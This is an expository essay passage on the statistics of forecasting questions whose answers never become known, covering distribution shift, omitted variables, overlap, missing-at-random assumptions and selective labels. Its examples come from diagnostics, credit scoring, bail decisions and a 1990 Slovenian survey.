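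Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extend multicalibration to weights h(x, y) that depend on the outcome as well as the features. If the collection of weights contains the ratio of new to old probability of (x, y) for each population of interest, a forecaster that satisfies the condition on the old data is marginally calibrated in all those populations. With a tolerance of α, relabelling its outputs can reduce its squared error in any of them by at most 2√α. They require calibration on only one source population, unlike Wald and colleagues, but they need these ratios for the other populations.

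A forecaster that meets the extended condition may not exist. With weights that depend only on the features, η always qualifies. With h(x, y) = y, Wu and colleagues show that the forecast would have to equal the outcome itself. Label shift causes the same problem. For the move from the screening clinic to the hospital, the weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for sick patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for healthy ones. For a calibrated forecast p, the weighted error is

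p(1 − p) × 2.5 − (1 − p)p × 0.625 = 1.875 p(1 − p),

which is zero only if p is 0 or 1. No forecaster that uses only the test result can therefore be calibrated in both places. It would have to know which place the patient was in. Wald and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the domain has no direct effect on the outcome, so the prevalence can change only through recorded causes.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on predictions of income, regional poverty and ships' power consumption. When the income test data included new occupations, the method's typical error was 0.428, compared with 0.487 for standard training and 0.332 for a model trained on labelled data from the new population. The method achieved less than half the error reduction that training on the labelled data did. For poverty, the correlation improved from 0.48 to 0.50, which was much smaller than the variation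 between runs.

### When the new population has no labels

Both approaches use outcomes to learn how the true rates vary between populations, then assume that this pattern extends to the new population. Checking this assumption requires labels from the new population.

Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough and 20% of other patients do. If 20% of the labelled patients have pneumonia, then 32% of the labelled patients cough, and half of those who cough have pneumonia. In a new population, 50% of patients cough and nobody is tested. Under covariate shift, the right forecast for a coughing patient is still 0.5. Under label shift, the prevalence must have risen to 50%, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the right forecast is 0.8. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. If the disease has also begun to cause different symptoms, any forecast between 0 and 1 could be right.

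More unlabelled patients would not show which kind of shift occurred. They can sometimes rule out label shift, but never covariate shift, which allows any mix of features. For example, if 80% of patients in one outcome group cough and 20% in the other, no prevalence could produce a new population in which 90% cough, so label shift alone could not explain it. Lipton and colleagues call the task impossible without assumptions about how the populations differ.

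The method of Wald and colleagues can discard a feature whose relation to the outcome varied among the labelled domains, but not one whose relation was stable there and changes only in the new population. The method of Wu and colleagues requires the ratio of new to old probability for each pair of features and outcome, and without labels from the new population a tester can estimate only the ratio for the features. If the unresolvable questions are a single population in which no answer ever appears, a tester can vary the source, year or subject of the resolvable questions and see how much the true rates change. But this gives a rough idea of how large η_u(x) − η_r(x) might be only if the difference between resolvable and unresolvable questions resembles the differences among resolvable ones.

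When the relation between features and outcome has changed, Cai and colleagues recommend either collecting and labelling new data or finding additional features that make the relation similar in both populations. Only the second option is possible when the questions cannot be resolved.

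## Which features the forecast is conditioned on

Whether two populations differ by covariate shift or concept shift depends on which features of each question are recorded. The same questions, with the same answers, can show pure covariate shift under one set of features and concept shift under another. Anyone who claims that the true rates are stable has to say which features they are conditioned on.

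### Leaving a variable out

Let U be a yes-or-no fact that the record X omits, such as whether a growth feels soft. Suppose that the rates given both X and U are the same for resolvable and unresolvable questions, so the shift is pure under the fuller description. Write η(x, 1) for the rate when U is present and η(x, 0) for the rate when it is absent. Let g_r(x) and g_u(x) be the shares of resolvable and unresolvable questions with record x in which U is present. The rate given x alone is an average over U:

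η_r(x) = g_r(x) η(x, 1) + (1 − g_r(x)) η(x, 0),

and likewise for η_u(x), with g_u(x) in place of g_r(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

η_u(x) − η_r(x) = (g_u(x) − g_r(x)) · (η(x, 1) − η(x, 0)).

Suppose that, among questions with the same recorded evidence, the answer is yes 80% of the time when feature U is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. Suppose also that U is present in 25% of the resolvable questions with that evidence and 75% of the unresolvable ones. The rate of yes answers given the evidence is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 among resolvable questions and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 among unresolvable ones. A forecaster who sees only the evidence and is conditionally calibrated on resolvable questions forecasts 0.35, which is 0.30 too low for unresolvable questions. A forecaster who also sees U, and is conditionally calibrated on resolvable questions,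 forecasts 0.8 when U is present and 0.2 when it is absent, which is correct in both populations.

The difference disappears if U has no bearing on the answer once x is known, or if U is equally common in both populations among questions with record x. U can therefore be much more common among unresolvable questions overall without causing this difference, as long as the recorded features account for that imbalance.

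Cai and colleagues deliberately produced a concept shift by omitting a feature. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education, then tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they decomposed the extra loss, they attributed a substantial part of it to a change in the distribution of the outcome given the features.

Sometimes the missing variable is only a record of whether a measurement was taken. Suppose the clinic writes "normal" whenever nobody measured the blood marker, which happens at random for 10% of the growths that surgeons remove and 50% of those they leave. Among irregular growths recorded as normal, the malignancy rate is then about 0.63 for the removed ones and 0.70 for those left. If the clinic also records whether it took the measurement, the rates are 0.6 for a measured normal marker and 0.75 for an unmeasured one,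 in both populations. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that adding indicators of whether each value was measured turns the problem into covariate shift, provided that whether a value is missing depends at most on features that are always observed.

A proxy for U can remove part of the error. If the record contains a proxy that matches U 90% of the time in both populations, the gap of 0.30 in the example above falls to about 0.13 for either value of the proxy. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) simulates populations that differ in the average of a hidden variable affecting both the feature and the outcome. A regression on the feature alone gets the direction of the relation wrong. Adding summary statistics of each population's features corrects the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improves the predictions further. A tester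 can also compute such statistics for unresolvable questions, but needs several populations with known answers to learn how to use them.

Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, describe a similar case, in which a model that predicts heart disease from obesity can fail on recent smokers, who are often underweight and at high risk. They asked people to suggest additional reasons why a training example's features would lead to its outcome, then trained a model to do well under the worst plausible shift in those reasons. Accuracy rose by 5–10% on rotated digits and by 1.5–5% on police stops in New York. But the model still sees only x when it predicts, so it must give the same forecast for a given x even when the true rate differs between populations. In the example above, the forecast with the smallest worst-case squared error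 is 0.5, which is not the true rate in either population.

Adding features usually makes stable rates more plausible, but not always. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions an exception known as M-bias. In a simple case of this kind, surgeons operate only on patients who live near the clinic, and half of all growths are malignant among both nearby and distant patients. Suppose the clinic also records who came to a follow-up visit, and patients come if they live nearby or have a malignant growth. Among those who came, the malignancy rate is still 0.5 for nearby patients but 1 for distant ones, so the extra feature has created a concept shift.

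### The two extreme descriptions

If the features identify the question completely, for example by giving the patient's name and the position of the growth, then η(x) is 1 or 0, because the growth is already either malignant or benign. The relation between features and answer is then trivially stable, since the answer is the same whether or not anyone finds it out. But a forecaster is conditionally calibrated given these features only if it states 1 for every malignant growth and 0 for every benign one, which requires knowing the answers. Overlap also fails for every question, because no growth is both removed and left in place.

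Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, reaches the same limit by considering decisions. If a user carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds a fixed threshold, the forecasts need to be right only on average over the days with a given forecast. To guarantee the best possible combination of daily decisions, the forecasts would have to equal the outcomes.

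At the opposite extreme, the only feature is the forecast itself. Conditional calibration then requires the rate of yes answers given a forecast of p to be p, which is the definition of marginal calibration. The survival proof still applies, but its equal-rates premise is now that the share of yes answers at each forecast is the same in both populations, which is the conclusion the user wanted.

In the earlier A/B example, the change in the mix of the two types is therefore pure covariate shift when we condition on type, but concept shift when we condition on the forecast alone.

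### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this dependence on the description the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says that an event can be classified in various ways and that its probability can change with the classification. An irregular growth with a raised marker belongs to the class of irregular growths, where the malignancy rate is 0.75, the class of growths with a raised marker, where it is 0.65, and the class of growths with both features, where it is 0.9. Philosophers usually treat this as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability by relative frequency, but Hájek argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations have versions of it too.

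Calibration does not solve the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that we can read a calibrated score as an individual's probability only if we already know the right reference class for that individual, and anyone who knew that would not need calibration to interpret the score. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues more optimistically that when a system makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can reduce the problem across the whole set, but the problem remains for any single individual. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) surveys attempts to define a risk for one person and finds the concept "subtle and elusive".

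Höltgen argues that a probability is the output of a method that builds an abstract description of a case and turns it into a number. The event can be in the past, as long as its outcome is unavailable to the forecaster. For example, a forecast of 0.35 that a dead man committed a crime means that the method puts his case in a group where the answer is yes about 35% of the time. On this view the reference class problem is not really a problem, because users can choose a method designed to be calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to them.

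This answer works well for rain, but it is less satisfying for unresolvable questions. Höltgen expects past calibration to continue because most large samples resemble the population they come from. If a method's average error over the population were 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 questions would show an error below 0.05. Höltgen notes that this reasoning applies only if there is reason to believe the sample is unbiased. Resolvable questions are not a random sample of all questions. In the omitted-variable example, the answer is yes in 35% of the resolvable cases with the dead man's evidence and in 65% of the unresolvable ones. The population is part of the reference class, and the relevant population for the dead man's case is the unresolvable questions.

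### Rich records and overlap

Recording more features makes it more plausible that the answer is unrelated to resolvability given those features, but it also makes it easier to predict which cases are resolvable. Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments from non-experimental data face the same problem, with "treated" in place of "resolvable". They need the choice of treatment to be unrelated to patients' prospects given the recorded features, and they need treated and untreated patients with the same features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that recording more features makes the first requirement more plausible but the second harder to meet.

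Suppose a record contains yes-or-no features that are independent of one another within each population, and that each is present in 60% of resolvable questions and 40% of unresolvable ones. Each feature alone is only weak evidence of which population a question belongs to. The table shows the effect of adding features to the record, with equal numbers of questions in the two populations. The last column is the effective sample size introduced earlier.

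| Features recorded | Questions a classifier can assign to the right population | Effective number out of 10,000 resolvable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | about 8,600 |
| 10 | 73% | about 2,100 |
| 25 | 85% | about 210 |
| 100 | 98% | fewer than 1 |

Every combination of features occurs in both populations, so overlap holds formally however many features a record has, but by 100 features there is practically none. D'Amour and colleagues therefore study strict overlap, in which every case has at least some fixed chance of belonging to each group. If that minimum is 10%, the odds cannot exceed 9 to 1, so a record can contain at most five of these features. With six, the odds for an extreme record are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1.

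Their main theorem limits the average difference between the groups. For independent yes-or-no features, two groups of equal size and a minimum chance of 10%, the share of cases with a given feature can differ between the groups by at most 1.33/√d, averaged over the d features. The limit is 13 percentage points for 100 features and 1.3 points for 10,000. It can be much looser if the features are strongly correlated, for example because a few underlying factors drive them all. Forecasting on unresolvable questions needs only one side of the condition, that every unresolvable question could have been resolvable. The five-feature limit above uses only that side, so it still applies.

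A user could also rely on the forecaster only for questions that resemble resolvable ones, which corresponds to what researchers call trimming. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases with at least a 10% chance of belonging to each group cannot exceed ten times the best classifier's error rate. With 100 features that limit is about 22%, and the actual share is about 6%. The user would have to ignore the forecaster on nearly all unresolvable questions.

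Using a coarser record restores overlap but allows hidden differences again. The conflict is sharpest when U determines whether a question is resolvable. If we record U, no unresolvable question has a resolvable match. If we omit it, g_r(x) is 0 and g_u(x) is 1, or the reverse, so the forecaster is wrong by the full difference between η(x, 1) and η(x, 0). To avoid both problems, the record must omit U but contain enough other information to make U irrelevant to the answer. Such a record may exist. For example, if a flood destroyed half of a laboratory's samples, it determines which questions are resolvable but is unrelated to the answers, so the record can omit it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for ways to remove this kind of information from the features.

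### Smoothness, shared structure and summaries

One way to handle missing overlap is to assume that similar records have similar rates. If the malignancy rate can change by at most 0.01 per year of age, the rate at 95 is within 0.05 of the rate at 90, even if surgeons never operate on anyone over 90. With many features, however, similar records are hard to find. If a record has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, the closest of 10,000 resolvable records typically differs from a new one in about 31 of them. Assuming similar rates also doesn't help when a variable is omitted. In the example with U, the records are identical, but the rates are 0.35 and 0.65.

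A forecaster can sometimes estimate a missing rate by assuming that a feature has the same effect across groups. Suppose surgeons never remove smooth growths with a normal marker, so the clinic knows only the other three malignancy rates: 0.9 for irregular growths with a raised marker, 0.6 for irregular growths with a normal marker, and 0.4 for smooth growths with a raised marker. For irregular growths, a raised marker multiplies the odds of malignancy by 6, from 1.5 to 9. If it does the same for smooth growths, the missing rate is 0.1, which is correct in this example. But the three known rates are compatible with any value for the fourth. A tester with more features could hide the outcomes for one kind of resolvable question, predict its rate from the others and check the prediction. A correct prediction would support the assumption, but only for questions whose answers are available.

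The remaining reply is to condition on a summary that keeps only what matters in the record. D'Amour and colleagues discuss two kinds. A balancing score contains everything in the record that predicts group membership, so overlap in the score guarantees overlap in the full record. This helps if, for example, only a patient's county and a lottery decide who gets an autopsy, but then, among patients from the same county, the answer must be unrelated to whether the question can be resolved. A prognostic score contains everything in the record that predicts the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, the true rate η(x) is a prognostic score. Conditioning on it requires only that each value of η occur in both populations, which is a much weaker form of overlap.

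But a summary that is sufficient for resolvable questions may not be sufficient for unresolvable ones. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) gives conditions under which covariate shift relative to a summary implies covariate shift relative to all the information. The rate given the summary must be the same in both populations, and the summary must contain everything relevant to the answer in both. We can use resolvable questions to test sufficiency only in their own population. If the summary is η, the equal-rates condition is the same as in the extreme case where the forecast is the only feature.

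Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, build such a summary of text to estimate the effect of an attribute such as politeness. The full text determines whether a message is polite, so no impolite message has the same text as a polite one. They therefore train a model to keep the information that bears on the outcome and drop what predicts only the attribute. A forecaster could do the same with resolvability as the attribute and the answer as the outcome, but it would learn what bears on the answer from resolvable questions alone. The summary can also lose information needed to predict the outcome. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which, for this reason, making the summaries of two populations look alike works worse than ordinary training on the old population.

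Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, delete words that reveal the group before training. To compare positive and negative product reviews, they remove words such as "loved" and "hated" and keep the rest, including whether the product is a book or a film. They prove that overlap is preserved if the remaining text predicts the group only through the attributes that need to be adjusted for, and in their simulations such masking reduced bias. They warn against erasing every trace of the group, because those attributes predict it too. Replacing words with a blank can also reveal the group, since the blanks form a pattern.

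An editor preparing a record of a criminal case could likewise delete the sentence "police never tested the sample" because it shows that the question is unresolvable. But if the police skipped the test because a witness had already cleared the suspect, the sentence is evidence about his guilt. The editor has to decide why the police skipped the test, and cases in which they did test the sample cannot settle that.

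## Whether unresolvable questions keep the same relation

The equal-rates premise requires unanswered questions to have the same rate of yes answers as answered questions with the same features. For any unanswered question, we therefore have to ask whether the lack of an answer is itself evidence about what the answer would be, just as an editor might ask whether a test the police skipped is evidence about the suspect.

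### Missing at random

Let R be 1 for a resolvable question and 0 for an unresolvable one. The premise is then

P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 1)

for every feature value x found in both populations. Once we know the features, learning whether a question can be resolved tells us nothing more about its answer. Statisticians call this condition missing at random, a term from a taxonomy that Donald Rubin published in 1976. As *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) explains the taxonomy, values are missing at random if their absence depends only on things that the analyst observes, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves.

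Results can be missing at random even if some are much more likely to be missing than others. Surgeons could remove 90% of irregular growths and 10% of smooth ones, and the results for the rest would still be missing at random if only the outline influenced the choice. Terminology varies, and *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) uses "missing completely at random" when missingness is independent of the outcomes given the covariates. When each question has a single answer, this is the same condition as missing at random.

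Independence is symmetric, so the condition has a second form:

P(R = 1 | X = x, Y = 1) = P(R = 1 | X = x, Y = 0).

Among questions with the same features, yes answers are as likely to become known as no answers. This form of the condition is often easier to judge because it concerns how answers become known.

### When the answer affects whether it becomes known

Suppose researchers run 1,000 drug trials with the same recorded features, and the drug beats the placebo in 20% of them. They publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, which is 160 of each. A reader who sees only published results can resolve only those 320 questions, so the success rate among resolved questions is 0.5. The 680 unpublished trials include 40 successes, a rate of about 0.06. A forecaster that is conditionally calibrated on the published trials also predicts 0.5 for the unpublished ones, which is more than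 eight times the actual rate.

The size of this error depends on how strongly the answer affects resolution. Let ρ₁ be the share of yes answers that become known and ρ₀ the share of no answers that do. The odds of yes among resolved questions are the true odds times ρ₁/ρ₀, and among the rest they are the true odds times (1 − ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₀). Dividing one by the other cancels the true odds:

odds of η_r(x) = k × odds of η_u(x), where k = [ρ₁/(1 − ρ₁)] / [ρ₀/(1 − ρ₀)].

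For the trials, k = 4/0.25 = 16. The table gives the right forecast for an unresolvable question when the rate among resolvable questions with the same features is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

| k | Resolvable rate 0.1 | Resolvable rate 0.5 | Resolvable rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

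If no answers are the ones more likely to become known, k is below 1 and the forecasts are too low.

### Why resolvable questions cannot test the assumption

The reader of the trials sees 160 successes, 160 failures and 680 gaps. The reader would see the same counts if the drug worked in 500 of the 1,000 trials and researchers published 32% of them without regard to the result. The results would then be missing at random, and the success rate among unpublished trials would be 0.5 rather than 0.06. The counts are compatible with any success rate among unpublished trials from 0 to 1, so without further assumptions the overall success rate could be anything from 0.16 to 0.84.

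Molenberghs and colleagues prove that any model in which missing values affect their own absence has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. The fitted model has three parts: how often each pattern of missing values occurs, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones. The observed data depend only on the first two parts, so replacing the third with the distribution that missing at random implies leaves their probability unchanged. Because the two models differ only in their predictions about the missing values, a test can favour one over the other only by assuming in advance how the missing values affect their own absence.

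*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) shows, for a general construction of this kind, that the observed data have the same distribution under the original model and its counterpart, so no statistic calculated from the observations can tell the two models apart, however large the sample.

*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that some versions of the assumption do have testable consequences. If two yes-or-no variables can each be missing, there are nine possible kinds of observation and therefore eight free proportions. A model that adds enough independence conditions may need only seven parameters, so the data can contradict it. This kind of test isn't available for a single answer with a complete record of features. For each feature value, the data supply the share of questions resolved and the rate of yes answers among them. Missing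 at random needs exactly these two numbers, so the data can't contradict it.

### The argument for equal rates

Belief in the assumption therefore has to rest on an argument about how questions get their answers and how people find them out. The argument has three premises:

- True answer: the unresolvable question has an answer, even though nobody will learn it.
- Same mechanism: the process that produces answers works in the same way whether or not anyone checks.
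- Complete record: the features capture whatever affects both the answer and whether anyone finds it out.

These premises are enough for the following reason. Let the answer be Y = g(X, V), where V is everything outside the record that helps determine the answer. Under the true-answer premise, Y exists for every question, and under the same-mechanism premise, g is the same for all of them. Let resolvability be R = h(X, W), where W is the unrecorded influences on checking. By the complete-record premise, V and W are independent given X. Once X is known, R therefore gives no further information about V or Y, so resolvable and unresolvable questions with the same X have equal rates. The complete-record premise must also exclude a direct effect of the answer on checking, which was the problem in the drug trials.

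Some questions are unresolvable because they have no answer. For example, there may be no fact about whether a novelist would have enjoyed a sequel written after her death. Such a question has no true rate, so a forecast on it can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A defender of the claim can reply that it covers only questions with answers, and that many vague questions can be replaced with precise ones. This reply is sound, but the user of a forecast may not know which kind of question she has asked, because the number looks the same for both.

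One objection to the same-mechanism premise is that checking changes behaviour. If restaurants know when an inspector is due, 90% of kitchens might be clean on inspection days, compared with 60% on ordinary days. But most checks come too late to affect the outcome. Examining a growth in a laboratory, for example, does not make it malignant. Where people do expect a check and adapt to it, surprise checks are a better guide to what happens on unchecked days. The premise is therefore stronger for events that were already settled when somebody decided whether to check than for the behaviour of people who know they are being watched.

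The complete-record premise faces the most serious objection. People usually have reasons for checking one thing and not another. These reasons often bear on the answer, and people rarely write all of them down. The answer also affects whether people discover it, as when they notice a large theft but not a small one.

A defender has two replies. First, the premise is weaker than it seems, because an unrecorded factor does harm only if it is related to both the answer and checking, as the formula for an omitted variable showed. Second, a small failure causes a small error. If k is at most 2, the correct value for a forecast of 0.5 is at least 0.33, so the forecast may still be useful. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) takes this second approach, limiting how much unrecorded factors can matter and deriving the range of predictive performance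 consistent with those limits. But choosing the limit still requires knowledge of how people decide what to check, and recording more features to make k smaller runs into the conflict with overlap described above.

The true-answer and same-mechanism premises seem safe for a large share of ordinary factual questions, but the complete-record premise needs a separate defence in almost every case.

### Five kinds of unresolvable question

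| Question | True answer | Same mechanism | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a coin landed, when the record of the toss is lost | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the loss was an accident |
| A measurement that costs too much | Yes | Yes | Only if suspicion played no part in who paid for it |
| A person's private intention | Usually | Doubtful, since asking can change it | Rarely |
| What would have happened under another choice | Disputed | Usually, for small changes | Only if the record holds the reasons for the choice |
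| The result of an action blocked for its high forecast risk | Disputed | Usually | Yes, if the forecast alone decided, but then overlap fails |

The lost coin toss is the ideal case, and changing how the record was lost shows how other cases can go wrong. If a flood destroys part of a notebook of fair coin tosses, heads is as likely on the lost pages as on the surviving ones. Suppose instead that a gambler who always bets on heads keeps the notebook and tears out half of the pages that record tails. About two thirds of the surviving tosses are then heads, and all of the missing ones are tails, even though the coin is the same.

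Some questions go unresolved because measuring the answer costs too much. For example, a town may be able to afford lead tests for only 50 of its 1,000 gardens. If it chooses them by lottery, the untested gardens have the same rate of contamination as tested gardens with the same features. If it tests gardens whose owners are worried, the tested gardens will probably be more contaminated than untested gardens with the same features, because the owners may know things that the town's files omit, such as where an old paint shed stood. Cost can also depend on a recorded feature, such as the depth of rock. Rock too deep to drill may differ from shallow rock, and no drillable rock has the same recorded depth.

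Private intentions raise doubts about all three premises. A person who has not made up her mind has no intention to report, and asking her may prompt her to form one. People also conceal intentions because of what those intentions are, so k can be large. An employee who plans to steal is less likely to say so than one who plans to take a holiday. People may also answer falsely, so questions that appear resolved may not be.

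When a judge refuses bail, "we are blind to the counterfactual" (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) because we cannot observe whether the defendant would have fled if released. There may be no fact about what a particular person would have done. It is easier to accept that people with his record would have fled at some rate, and a forecast can aim at that rate. The same-mechanism premise is plausible because a different decision would not have changed the defendant's character or history. The complete-record premise fails if the judge relied on something that nobody wrote down, such as the defendant's behaviour in court.

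When a system blocks an action, what would have happened without the block is a counterfactual. Suppose a bank's system blocks every payment whose forecast chance of fraud exceeds 20%. The forecast is a function of the record, so the record fully determines which payments go through. Given the record, the answer can't affect whether the question is resolved, so the missing-at-random condition holds trivially. But no payment with the same record as a blocked one goes through, so there is no resolvable payment to compare it with. If the forecaster wrongly gives 0.3 to a harmless kind of payment, no outcome will ever correct it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty with bail, where earlier decisions censor the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. This may be part of why *Learning under selective labels in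 the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, finds that standard corrections for sample selection often fail in such settings even without unobserved factors.

The bank could restore overlap by letting a few random high-risk payments through. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses data from a micro-lender that approved a random sample of loans in this way. That is acceptable when the worst result is an unpaid loan, but not when a forecaster considers the actions likely to kill someone. If the bank's staff can instead overrule the system, some high-risk payments go through, but they are the ones that looked innocent to a person who knew more than the record contains. This restores overlap but violates the premise that the record is complete.

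### A survey before a plebiscite

Hidden answers occasionally become known later, and researchers can then check the assumption. In December 1990 Slovenia held a plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, and people who stayed at home counted as voting no. About four weeks earlier, a survey had asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. About a quarter answered "don't know" to at least one of the two questions.

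Molenberghs and colleagues compare estimates of the yes share with the actual result, which was 0.885.

| Method | Estimated yes share |
|---|---|
| Only people who answered both questions | 0.929 |
| Missing at random, using both questions | 0.892 |
| Missing at random, also using a question about secession | 0.883 |
| A model in which the hidden answers affect non-response | 0.782 |
| Every incomplete answer counted as no, or as yes | 0.694 to 0.904 |

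The two estimates that assume missing at random are within a percentage point of the result. They differ from the first row because they use partial answers. Eighty-six people either opposed independence or said they would stay at home, but left the other question open. Each was a certain no, whatever their missing answer was, and keeping only complete answers discards them. The recorded features therefore mattered a great deal, even under the simplest available assumption about the missing answers.

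The survey also illustrates the theorem. Two of the models in which missingness depends on the hidden answers fit the observed table perfectly, as does their common missing-at-random counterpart, yet they fill in the hidden cells very differently. Molenberghs and colleagues examined nine models, whose estimates of the yes share ran from 0.741 to 0.892. They take the plebiscite as evidence that missing at random is a sensible main assumption. That seems fair for surveys like this one, but the plebiscite gives only a single total. Errors about different groups of voters could have cancelled, and some people may have changed their minds in the four weeks before the vote.

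### Patients whom nobody verified

In studies of diagnostic tests, doctors often perform the procedure that confirms the disease on only some patients, because it is expensive or invasive. Patients who test positive are much more likely to undergo it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* states that the test's predictive values (the rates of disease among people who test positive and of health among people who test negative) are unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets the procedure, but are affected if doctors also use other information about the patient. A predictive value is a rate of yes answers given a forecast, so this is the earlier result about marginal calibration for a forecaster with two possible outputs.

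An early correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that disease is equally common in verified and unverified patients with the same test result. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients test positive and 800 test negative. Doctors verify 180 of the positives and find disease in 90. They verify 80 of the negatives and find disease in 4. Among verified patients, the test detected 90 of 94 cases, a sensitivity of 96%. The correction applies the 50% disease rate to all 200 positives and the 5% rate to all 800 negatives, which gives 100 cases detected and 40 missed, a sensitivity of 71%.

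The correction relies on the assumption that verification depended only on the test result. If doctors verified the 80 negatives because the patients had worrying symptoms, the disease rate among the 720 unverified negatives might be 1% instead of 5%. The test would then have missed about 11 cases instead of 40, and its sensitivity would be about 90%. With no assumption, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 11% to 96%. A study can narrow this range by recording symptoms and applying the correction within each group of similar patients, provided that doctors verified some patients in every group.

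### Loans to applicants whom a lender would have refused

Lenders learn who repays only among the applicants they accept. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used data from a British credit provider that accepted virtually everyone who applied during a period in 1997. The provider also recorded whether its scoring rule would normally have accepted each of the 12,208 applicants, and the rule would have refused about a third of them. Crook and Banasik counted a loan as bad if the account went to debt recovery within 12 months.

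They fitted one logistic model to applicants whom the rule would have accepted and another to a sample of all applicants, then tested both on 4,069 applicants, including some the rule would have rejected. In a second experiment, they built their own acceptance rule from Scottish applicants, used it to sort 9,668 English and Welsh applicants into five bands, and fitted a model to the best band alone. They withheld some of the rule's variables from this model. The table gives the AUC and the share of applicants classified correctly, first for new applicants of the same kind as those the model was trained on, then for all applicants.

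| Model learned from | AUC, same kind | AUC, all applicants | Correct, same kind | Correct, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be accepted applicants | 0.793 | 0.782 | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| All applicants | 0.784 | 0.784 | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Best band only (second experiment) | 0.865 | 0.782 | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| All applicants (second experiment) | 0.805 | 0.805 | 73.7% | 73.7% |

A lender that tested the best-band model on its own accepted applicants would have expected 89.3% correct decisions, but the model got only 70.2% right on the full population. Most of this 19.1-point drop occurred because the other applicants were harder to classify. Even a model trained on everyone was right only 73.7% of the time, so training on the best band alone lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. One would expect this pattern if the relation between features and repayment were much the same for accepted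 and refused applicants while the mix differed.

Crook and Banasik also tried weighting each accepted applicant by the inverse of the estimated probability of acceptance. This lowered the AUC on all applicants slightly, to 0.777 in the first experiment, and lowered it much more for the best band, to 0.737. If the relation is stable and the model already captures it, reweighting has little bias to remove and mainly adds noise. Thomas, Banasik and Crook (2003) likewise found only a minimal difference in classification accuracy between models based on accepted applicants and models based on all applicants. Banasik's *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* describes the room for improvement in that study as distinct but modest.

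This evidence supports only limited conclusions about unresolvable questions in general, for two reasons. First, the provider's rule was a statistical model that nobody could overrule, and the new model had almost all of the rule's variables, so the complete-record premise held nearly by construction. Crook and Banasik explain that the missing outcomes are no longer missing at random if the old rule uses variables that affect repayment and that the new model lacks. Second, the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If refused applicants had twice the odds of defaulting as accepted ones with the same features, every forecast for them would be too low, but the ranking within each group would be unchanged. The share classified correctly is more sensitive to such errors, but it too can stay nearly the same when the forecasts are moderately wrong.

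### Defendants whom judges detained

Bail decisions are a harder test because a judge sees the defendant in person, while the data contain only the file. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives an extreme hypothetical in which young men are the riskiest group and judges demand bail from them while releasing everyone else. The released young people are then all women, but the file lists only age, not sex. Suppose that 50% of young men, 10% of young women and 20% of older people would fail to appear, with equal numbers of young men and women. The true rate for young people is 30%, but the rate among those released is 10%, so young people look safer than older people. The forecast for a detained young person would be 10%, when it should be 50%.

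The paper also argues that risk rankings are relatively robust to such hidden factors in practice. This is reassuring for a court that wants to detain the riskiest tenth of defendants, but less so for anyone who needs the probability itself, because errors that ruin calibration can leave the ranking unchanged.

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the missing outcomes with a method called contraction, which uses differences between judges. Suppose judges receive similar sets of cases. The most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 80, of whom 16 fail to appear. The analyst takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 10 the forecaster rates riskiest. If 12 of the remaining 80 failed to appear, the forecaster would have done better than the strict judge at the same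 release rate. The comparison works even when judges use unrecorded information, and Lakkaraju and colleagues apply it to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. But it leaves out the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained, so it can't show whether forecasts for them are right.

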